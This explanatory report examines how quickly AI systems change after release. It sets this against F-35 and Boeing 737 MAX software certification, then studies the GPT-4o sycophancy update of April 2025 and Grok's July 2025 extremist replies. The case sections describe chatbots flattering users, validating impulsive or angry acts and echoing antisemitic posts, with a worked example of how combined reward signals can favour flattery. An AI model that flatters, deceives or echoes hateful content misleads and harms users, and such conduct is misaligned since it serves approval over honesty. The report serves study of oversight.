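# Software distribution and instant deployment as a source of AI's pace

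## What the argument claims and how an AI system changes after release

A common argument in AI governance, the study of how states and institutions can oversee artificial intelligence, is that AI is harder to control than weapons or aircraft because its capability is in its software. Missiles and airliners must be manufactured, and they need trained crews and spare parts before they enter service. A new version of an AI model needs none of this and can reach users around the world within days. Many writers on arms control and AI policy therefore conclude that the institutions that oversee hardware are a poor template for overseeing AI.

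The argument has four steps:

1. A file holds what the model can do. It contains the model's weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that determine the model's output.
2. Copying the file costs almost nothing.
3. The developer can change the file, or the software around it, without new hardware.
4. Users receive the change without doing anything.

If all four hold, an AI system changes faster than regulators can inspect it. For example, a regulator might examine a model in March, and by June the public might be using a different one under the same name.

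### Who makes the argument

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) state the argument most clearly in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They note that a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one, which makes a treaty on military AI hard to verify. They consider four responses. States could limit observable features such as a weapon's size or payload, regulate how AI systems behave, restrict computing hardware, or let inspectors examine the software. Software inspections would be unreliable if the permitted and banned weapons differed only in code, because "a state could simply update its software after inspectors left". Such an update would be quicker than building more missiles or enrichment plants, and far easier to repeat across a whole arsenal. Scharre and Lamberth think even intrusive inspections will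 verify little until states solve that problem.

Older inspections could rely on the size of what they were looking for. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, to confirm that none carried a banned SS-20 missile. Watching the gate would not work for an AI model's weights, which can leave a building over a network cable. Inspectors would also learn little from going inside. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, which distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that no physical trace in a data centre distinguishes a permitted computation from a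 prohibited one.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further and calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable" because anyone can copy weights instantly, developers can train in secret, and testing for a dangerous capability requires first building the system one wanted to restrict. The point about secret training looks overstated for the largest models, which need enormous numbers of chips. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes a milder argument. It says AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in "diffusion speed" and concludes that governance must work at "software speed", which treaties may be too slow to match.

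Scharre and Lamberth were writing about a state that cheats on a treaty. Most changes to AI systems happen through the same mechanism, but they are made by companies improving products and shipping them to customers. A company with no motive to hide an update may still have no duty to report it, which is a different problem from detecting a treaty violation.

### Who objects, and to what

Some people who stress that AI is software use this to argue against an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, a comment for the London institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) observe that a bomb requires plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium in specific forms, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of these materials. A country that is denied them cannot build the weapon.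 Afina and Lewis see no similar way to control AI, which they expect to be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source models multiply.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the same case using the concept of an excludable input, one that its owners can withhold and nobody else can do without. Uranium is such an input. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The essay argues that this control is unlikely to last, given reports of large-scale smuggling into China, the likelihood that Chinese firms will eventually catch up, and better algorithms that raise performance without better chips. Companies also profit from making their models widely available, an incentive that uranium enrichers never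 had to the same degree.

Both essays still recommend governing AI through something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which is best known for examining products before they go on sale. That is an odd recommendation if fast updates make any examination obsolete, and neither essay explains how such an agency would handle a product that changes every few weeks. Afina and Lewis come closest when they praise the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise its radio rules at regular conferences.

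*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the widest survey of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four areas: the early control of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. She found the same differences across these works. AI is intangible, it develops unusually fast, private companies lead it, compliance is hard to verify, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. She still considers the comparison useful, because much of what researchers take from it does not depend on the two technologies being alike. They take a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence from nuclear strategy, and warnings from past failures. For example, the Soviet Union rejected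 the Baruch Plan, the early American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The boldness of the early plans also makes it easier to discuss bold proposals for AI.

Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory in depth. Researchers who think the software objection is fatal had less reason to write a paper that would qualify, so her review is a good guide to the reasons on each side but a poor measure of how many researchers hold each view.

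Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, objects more directly and would have inspectors look at chips instead of code. He argues that, with preparation, verifying an AI treaty could become about as hard as verifying nuclear agreements, which states managed to do. He suggests that states start with an incomplete system whose gaps they could close quickly once the political will appeared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) supports him on the physical facts, noting that advanced chips are countable and expensive and that few companies can make them. It also notes that nothing physical limits copying once someone has access to a model's weights. Chip controls therefore affect who can build a large model much more than who can hold a copy of a finished one.

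The problem Scharre and Lamberth raise, that software can be updated after inspectors leave, also has a partial technical solution. *AI Verification*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that inspectors record a cryptographic hash of the code they examined. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file, and even a slight change to the file produces a different string. Hashing can show that a file has not changed, but inspectors still need some access to the machine to confirm that it is running that file. CSET therefore pairs hashing with a sensor that would detect the radiation a computer gives off as it runs code and flag anything abnormal.

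### How developers build and release a model

Whether the four steps hold depends on which part of an AI system changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes how a model is built. A language model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight sets the strength of one connection between them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

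Post-training then changes the behaviour or skills of the pre-trained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, such as radiology images. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, using human judgements or an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Post-training takes less computing power than pre-training but a lot of human labour.

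The developer then combines the model with other software to make a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Serving the system means loading the models' weights onto chips in a data centre and running a new calculation for each request, which is called inference. After launch, the developer can keep fine-tuning the model or connect it to new databases without repeating pre-training.

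According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. The shift towards post-training supports the software argument, since improvement now depends less on pre-training, the slowest and most visible stage. Greater reliance on computing at the time of use weakens it, because a model that uses more computing on each question needs more chips to serve each user.

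Release takes two main forms. With a hosted model, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and users reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other programs send requests. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. The difference matters for the four steps because cheap copying and automatic updates mostly apply to different models. A provider can change a hosted model for every user overnight, but outsiders can't copy it unless someone steals or leaks the weights. Open weights can be copied to thousands of machines, where each copy stays the same until its owner replaces it. Both properties apply when a company downloads open weights and hosts them for its own customers, who then depend on the company for updates much as they would with any hosted model.

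### Three layers of change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides the changes a provider can make after release into three layers: the model, the system and the surface.

Changes at the model layer alter the weights themselves. Developers can make them through further post-training or through distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Providers can also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can affect its answers. Users can't determine a model's precision from its name alone. For example, the hosting company Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compact format that it discloses, while its competitor Groq serves the same weights at a precision that it does not disclose.

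The system layer is everything between the weights and the user. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the provider puts before each conversation), classifiers that screen for harmful content, the tools the model may use, and routing, which assigns each request to a model. A provider can edit any of these without changing the weights.

Such edits can matter as much as training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed these improvements, along with fine-tuning, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and compared them by compute-equivalent gain. A gain of five means that the improved model performs as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the compute. Most of the improvements scored above five and some above twenty, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These estimates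 are based on other people's published results, for models that are now several generations old.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model with memory, tools and repeated attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT‑5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older material instead of deleting it, the same model, with unchanged weights, scored 38.3 per cent.

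OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher number, but the organisation behind the benchmark later found a gap in the same direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 98.6 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's memory features, both at the maximum reasoning level. Neither result shows that users suddenly received a stronger product, since OpenAI already had both settings switched on in ChatGPT. But an examiner who had certified GPT‑5.6 Sol on the strength of the first test would have badly underestimated the system people were using.

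The same model behaves differently depending on where a person uses it. Anthropic's *System prompts* documentation page for Claude states that the company periodically updates the prompt in its apps and that these updates do not apply to the API. A researcher who tests Claude through the API is therefore testing something slightly different from what the public uses in the apps.

Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent when it materially affects what users experience and the provider does not publicly disclose it. Such changes are easy to miss because the same name can refer to different models over time. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that lets a user call it again. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a new snapshot. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek published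 notes on those releases, so they were not silent by this definition, but a program that called deepseek-chat throughout would have used a series of different models without any change to its own code. Abraham and Bucknall add that current rules apply mainly to the model itself, although many of the changes happen in the system around it.

### Three speeds and four questions

Claims that AI moves too fast for its overseers often conflate three speeds. Development is the time it takes to create a capability, including months of pre-training and the years needed to build a large data centre. Delivery is the time from the decision to release until users have access. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised the model to some organisations that day and to paying ChatGPT subscribers, API customers and two outside cloud services over the following days. Diffusion is the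 spread of a technology into ordinary use across firms, institutions and countries, which some researchers expect to take decades however fast delivery is.

Some writers who make the argument mean the speed of delivery, and others mean the speed of development. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* is about delivery when it discusses diffusion, since its evidence is that models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Scharre and Lamberth also mean delivery when they describe a state sending an update to its own forces after the inspectors leave. Andersson Sundén and colleagues mean development. They contrast the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection protocols, which date from 1997 and still largely hold, with AI capabilities, which change every 6 to 24 months.

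If capabilities change substantially every year or so, inspectors have to keep rewriting their tests, which is laborious but possible. If a new version can arrive on any day, better tests do not help an inspector who visits once a year. Oversight then has to become continuous or focus on something that changes more slowly than software, and proposals for an international AI agency differ on this point. Slow diffusion would give governments time to respond to effects on employment, for example, because those depend on thousands of firms reorganising their work. It gives them little protection against a criminal, who needs only access to the software.

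To keep these speeds apart, one can ask how long a change to an AI system took to reach users and how long it took to reverse. The first question directly tests the claim about delivery. The second depends on how the model was released. A provider can restore yesterday's version of a hosted model, so the central control that spreads a mistake quickly may also help an overseer end it quickly. But nobody can recall an open-weight model from the machines that already hold it.

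The provider can nearly always see when a system has changed, while users may notice odd behaviour without knowing its cause. A regulator who learns of updates only from the press cannot rely on point-in-time approval, which is permission based on examining one version on one date. Physical limits also apply. Copying weights takes only a disk and a connection, but running a large model for millions of people takes chips and electricity, and their supply grows only as fast as new facilities can be built.

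## The F-35 and the Boeing 737 MAX: how long hardware and certified software take

People who claim that AI is harder to govern than weapons or aircraft assume that weapons and aircraft change slowly. They are right, but modern aircraft also run on software. If that software also takes years to change, the fact that AI is software cannot fully explain its speed.

### From contract to full production

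The US Department of Defense started the F-35 programme in 2001 to replace several ageing aircraft with one stealth fighter in three versions. The programme is unusually well documented because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed it every year since. Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, began production in 2006, while its engineers were still developing the aircraft. In 2012 the department pushed deliveries back by five to six years. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024), development of the original capabilities ended in 2018, and the programme entered full-rate production in March 2024, more than twenty years after it began.

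Full-rate production is a formal status that a programme earns by showing acceptable performance and reliability. Defense One (2024) reported that the Pentagon once expected the F-35 to reach it in 2019, but that pilots first had to complete 64 combat scenarios in a simulator. The Covid-19 pandemic and technical problems with the simulator delayed these tests until September 2023. By then, according to Breaking Defense (2023), Lockheed had built more than 900 aircraft in "low-rate" production. Deliveries had passed 1,100 by September 2025.

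Before that decision, developmental testing checks whether the aircraft and its software work as designed, and durability testing simulates years of use to find out which parts wear out early. In operational testing, military crews fly realistic missions to find out whether the aircraft can fight and survive. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a report from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), explains that crews generally fly the most demanding of these missions with the final software that front-line units will receive. A service can then declare initial operational capability, which usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it.

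The department ran these stages alongside production and is still dealing with the consequences. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) counts 830 requests from Lockheed to deliver aircraft that did not fully meet the contract, 475 of which were still open in March 2025. Many came from durability tests, which found parts that cracked or corroded earlier than expected, or that would need replacing before the required 8,000 flight hours. Unlike a software fault, a cracking part needs a mechanic and a spare for every affected aircraft.

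The F-35 is late even by the standards of American weapons, though by less than one might expect. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers the department's 75 largest conventional acquisition programmes. The 43 that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months (11 years) from programme start. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take 149 months. The remaining 15 had no reported date or a classified one. GAO expects the average to rise because several badly delayed programmes have yet to set new dates.

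Manufacturing explains only some of those 11 years. GAO blames much of the delay on management, particularly the department's habits of finalising requirements years in advance and starting programmes with immature technology. The F-15EX, a new version of a much older fighter, began with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years.

The 132 months are also a poor match for the few days a finished AI model takes to reach its subscribers. GAO's figure covers design, testing and manufacture up to the first usable units, while the AI figure covers only delivery. An update to an existing aircraft is a fairer comparison.

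### Finished aircraft waiting for software

The F-35 is in the middle of such an update. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the aircraft a new main processor, more memory, new cockpit displays and the software to run them. Many planned weapons and sensors depend on TR-3. Lockheed planned to deliver the first TR-3 aircraft in July 2023. It built them, but the software did not work properly on the new hardware. DOT&E reports that the armed services refused to accept the aircraft for a year, and Lockheed had to park them.

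To end the standoff, the programme produced a cut-down version of the software that disabled combat functions older F-35s already had. In July 2024 the services began accepting aircraft with this version and used them for training. By May 2025 the programme had accepted 174 aircraft that were not capable of combat and was withholding about $5 million of the payment for each. Lockheed expected to deliver combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in 2026, three years late.

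All 110 F-35s that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, compared with 61 days the year before. GAO names TR-3 as the main cause, and TR-3 had problems with hardware as well as software. The supplier of the new processor delivered too few units, late and with defects, and a new set of sensors was still in testing. Parts were also short across the production line. Lockheed told Defense One (2025) that it had completed all the TR-3 hardware and software its contract called for. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that F-35s could perform all their assigned missions only 25 per cent of the time in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed part of that year's drop to scarce parts, corrosion, and new aircraft that could not do their jobs because of software delays.

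We therefore can't use TR-3 to separate software delays from hardware delays. Two smaller episodes in the DOT&E report come closer to isolating software delays. The first was an update for older F-35s that kept their existing processors. The operational test team had a signed test plan in January 2023, but in February 2024 it halted testing because the software was unstable and had two critical faults. The second was a major new version of the F-35's logistics software, which runs on computers on the ground. Units began receiving it in June 2024, and the programme expected the last units to receive it between July and November 2025. DOT&E calls the upgrade unusually large, but the rollout alone was still expected to take over a year.

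### Twenty months to change the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test, because the fault was mainly in the software and the aircraft were already in service. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft three days later and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (Levin, 2020) described this as the longest grounding of a jetliner in US history.

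The software at fault was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS compensates by moving the horizontal stabiliser at the tail, which pushes the nose down. The original version relied on one sensor for the angle at which the wing meets the air. In both accidents, a false reading from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down. When the pilots used a switch to correct the movement and then released it, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

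Boeing's corrected software compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts once per event instead of repeatedly, and it stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. According to the FAA (2020), the change was neither "substantial" nor "significant" under its rules, so it did not require a complete new investigation of the aircraft. The review still took more than 40 FAA staff over 22 months and more than 60,000 hours of work. They also analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests.

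FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives the main steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2019 | Grounding order |
| November 2019 | End of the first tests of how the software behaves when a component fails |
| December 2019 | Workload tests with crews from four airlines |
| Mid-June 2020 | First audit of Boeing's software development |
| Week of 29 June 2020 | Certification flights |
| 13 August 2020 | End of the final failure tests |
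| 14 September 2020 | Final software audit |
| 22 September 2020 | End of the joint review of pilot training by American, Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators |
| 17 November 2020 | Approval of the new design |
| 18 November 2020 | End of the grounding order |

Writing a first version of the fix does not seem to have taken most of this time. A panel of outside experts was already reviewing Boeing's proposed changes to MCAS in spring 2019, within months of the grounding. The FAA then widened its review from MCAS to the system around it. It found an unlikely but dangerous failure in the flight-control computers that would have required pilots to react quickly. Boeing redesigned the software so that two computers check each other, which required more testing. A faster process would have risked returning the aircraft to service with this second fault unfixed.

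The steps in the table also catch different kinds of mistake. The audits checked that Boeing had turned its written safety requirements into code correctly. Code that meets those requirements can still overwhelm pilots, and the FAA considered excessive workload one of the causes of both crashes. The workload tests therefore had airline crews deal with realistic failures without being told what to do.

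Returning the 737 MAX to service also required changes to wiring, procedures and pilot training. The FAA found that some wiring in the tail control system did not meet its separation rules, so Boeing had to reroute it. Boeing also added or revised eight emergency procedures, and pilots at American airlines needed new training before they could fly the aircraft again. Boeing (2020) therefore said the end of the order allowed airlines to "take the steps necessary to resume service". The FAA also insisted on inspecting each newly built 737 MAX individually.

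Grounding the 737 MAX was much faster than changing it, but the FAA first had to recognise that a grounding was needed. After the first crash, it took nine days to order crews to follow a revised procedure, and it left the faulty software in use. The second crash came four months later. The FAA grounded the aircraft on the day it obtained evidence linking the two crashes.

### How much of the difference is the approval gate

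The new MCAS code was easy to copy, but Boeing first had to show a regulator that it was safe in that aircraft, with those sensors and with ordinary crews. The developer of a chatbot generally decides for itself when a new version is ready. Some of AI's speed therefore comes from not needing outside approval before a release. A government that required such approval would slow releases down, even though the files would still be easy to copy. Dangerous machines can sometimes be updated quickly too, since carmakers already send some software to vehicles over the air.

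Twenty months is probably far longer than a typical regulatory approval would take. The FAA called its review unprecedented, and the review followed 346 deaths and a loss of confidence in the original certification. A routine change to an airliner would get much less scrutiny.

Software development can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with safety. The US Air Force spent more than 13 years and over $7 billion on OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025. GAO attributes some of the trouble to a failure to incorporate users' feedback, which left a growing list of unresolved problems. AI companies ship software faster than the Pentagon partly because they are better at it.

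Requiring approval before release would not remove AI's advantage of faster delivery. After the FAA approved the 737 MAX changes, airlines still had to modify their aircraft and retrain their pilots. An approved update to a hosted model could reach every user within days, so the requirement would delay the update without slowing its spread. It would have even less effect on open weights that people have already downloaded.

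Scharre and Lamberth worry about updates sent after inspectors leave. Sending the code may be quick, but a military that wants its weapons to work has to test it first, and the F-35's testers have spent years finding software that crashed or failed to start. The need for testing is only a partial safeguard, because a state planning to cheat could test the forbidden version in secret and install it later, or accept a higher risk of failure than the US Air Force would.

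Approval doesn't guarantee safety. MCAS passed its original certification with the flaw that contributed to both crashes. An AI regulator would have an even harder job. An auditor can trace flight-control software back to written requirements and check that the code meets them, but nobody writes a model's weights to a specification. A regulator would therefore have to rely much more on testing the model's behavior, and would have to decide which updates are large enough to require retesting.

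## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: released in two days, withdrawn within a week

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without the kind of outside approval that Boeing had needed for the 737 MAX. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within a week. The company later explained the mistake in unusual detail, so readers can follow the update almost day by day from training to removal.

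### From release to rollback

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. That Friday, chief executive Sam Altman posted that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The same day's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentioned better problem-solving in science and maths, changes to when the model saves memories, and "subtle changes to the way it responds".

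Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) noted that OpenAI published no new benchmark results and had not yet made the update available through the API, so outside tests run through the API would have missed it.

Users complained almost immediately that the model was sycophantic, praising and agreeing with people whether or not they deserved it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes one user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Altman soon conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery, according to the AI news site The Decoder. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems, including answers that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger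 or urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users would follow later on 29 April.

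ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode. Some of them will not have used the chatbot during those five days, or will have chosen another model. But nobody had to install anything to receive the faulty version or to get rid of it.

### How OpenAI made the update

The April release was one of a series. OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT after its launch in May 2024, all focused on personality and helpfulness. It half-jokingly described the August 2024 update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and admitted that it did not yet have a good way to measure and explain exactly how the new answers differed from the old ones.

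To make an update, engineers test many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combine them in one model. They start with supervised fine-tuning on ideal answers, some written by people and some by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, scoring each answer with several reward signals, which might include whether it is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The result depends on which signals the engineers choose and how they weight them.

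The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

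Adjustments that look harmless separately can together make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80 per cent of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. An adjustment that lowers the main signal's share to 65 per cent leaves the honest answer ahead, by 6.95 to 6.4. A second adjustment of the same size gives the same result when engineers test it separately. Together, the two adjustments lower the share to 50 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5.

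OpenAI has not published the real weights it used, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give the simpler explanation that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

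### Why no check stopped it

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before release. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it. The company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

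OpenAI's own experts also spent time talking to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users, and had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a much more specific warning than its own account suggests.

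The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. A model that calls an ordinary user's bad idea brilliant could pass all these checks. The company had tests for deception and invented facts, but used them more to track progress than to stop releases. It reserved red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, for frontier models and risky new products.

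The last check was an A/B test, in which the company gave a small group of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. These users liked the update and, four employees told the Times, were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had just pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. This made the test a poor way to tell whether the model had become too eager to please.

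OpenAI had to weigh good test results against the unease of some of its experts, and it chose to launch. Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and A/B results over those experts. A regulator who received OpenAI's full results could easily have made the same mistake, because they would have seen good scores, satisfied users and a few people who disliked the model's tone. Examining the update before release would have helped only if someone had tested for flattery or been willing to block the release on a hunch.

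### A faster failure at xAI

A change outside the weights can spread even faster. On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X, began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks, sometimes unprompted. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company had changed code upstream of the chatbot at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and accidentally brought an old set of instructions back into use. The change was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

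Engineers noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran experiments to find the instructions responsible. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI found that these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts in the same thread instead of refusing or answering responsibly. The company removed the old code, reworked the system around it and published the new system prompt.

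This is xAI's own account, and the code change may not be the full explanation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, adding that the bot should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Both sets of instructions were only a few sentences long and pushed Grok in a similar direction, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the damage.

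### Quick to spread, quick to undo

Someone who worries about the pace of AI can point out that OpenAI gave a defective model to a huge number of people in two days, after it had passed the company's tests. Someone less worried can reply that OpenAI removed the model in one day, something no aircraft manufacturer could do with a faulty part. Both are right about what happened. But a company can only undo a fault that it has noticed, and the time this takes varies a great deal:

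| Change | Time before reversal | How the company noticed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days, including the rollback | User feedback and internal signals |
| o4-mini update, June 2025 | Less than a week | Automated monitoring |
| Grok code change, July 2025 | 16 hours | Staff saw the replies |
| GPT-5.2 thinking time, January 2026 | 25 days | Not stated |

In the June 2025 case, OpenAI changed a smaller model, o4-mini, to adjust the length of its answers. It withdrew the new version when automated tools detected an increase in flagged content. In the January 2026 case, OpenAI changed the settings that let users choose how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before it answers. It shortened two of them on purpose and a third, called Extended, by accident. A small cut in reasoning time is much harder to notice than a chatbot praising Hitler, and the Extended error lasted almost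 forty times as long.

Rolling back also requires a good version to return to. OpenAI went back to its late-March release, known internally as GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was sycophantic too. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. But GG was better at maths, science and coling than the version before it, and OpenAI wanted to keep those gains. A model's weights come as a single package, so the company could not keep the better maths and restore an older personality just by switching files. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. OpenAI therefore removed the worst version in five days but took more than three months to replace the milder one with something clearly better, much as the 737 MAX was grounded long before it was fixed.

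A rollback also doesn't undo what people have already done on a chatbot's advice. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The April update is unlikely to explain most of these cases, since it lasted only five days and some of the troubling conversations had begun by March. But the cases show why harm can't be judged only by how quickly a company withdraws an update.

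A staged rollout offers some protection, because the provider can start with a small group and stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI still releases models in stages, but the gaps can be short. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, GPT-6 began reaching paying users in the main chat product on 7 October 2026 and free users the next day. A one-day gap would probably not have been enough in April 2025, when OpenAI needed two days after the full release to decide that the model was faulty.

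### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when metrics looked good. It also promised to let volunteers try some updates early, announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and explain the known limitations of each one. These commitments were voluntary. Whether the law would require any notice depends on when it treats an updated model as a new one.

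OpenAI has only partly kept its promises about disclosure, which are the easiest for outsiders to check. It now announces more updates. In May 2025 it published a note about a small edit to GPT-4o's instructions on generating images, and in March 2026 it said that it was training GPT-5.3 Instant to stop using teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…". The clearest improvement is OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), a separate announcement for an update to an existing model, with sample answers, test results and a link to a safety report. In it, OpenAI also said that the new version would be used only for chat, while its Work and Codex products kept a different version of GPT‑5.6 Sol.

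Known limitations appear much less often. A June 2025 update to ChatGPT's voice mode came with a frank list of them, including occasional drops in audio quality and unintended sounds resembling adverts or background music. But the short notes on style changes to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026 describe improvements and no weaknesses in the new behaviour. The August 2026 announcement for GPT-5.6 Sol had no list of limitations either. OpenAI may not have known of any, but when it changes how a model talks to hundreds of millions of people, it could at least describe what it is unsure about.

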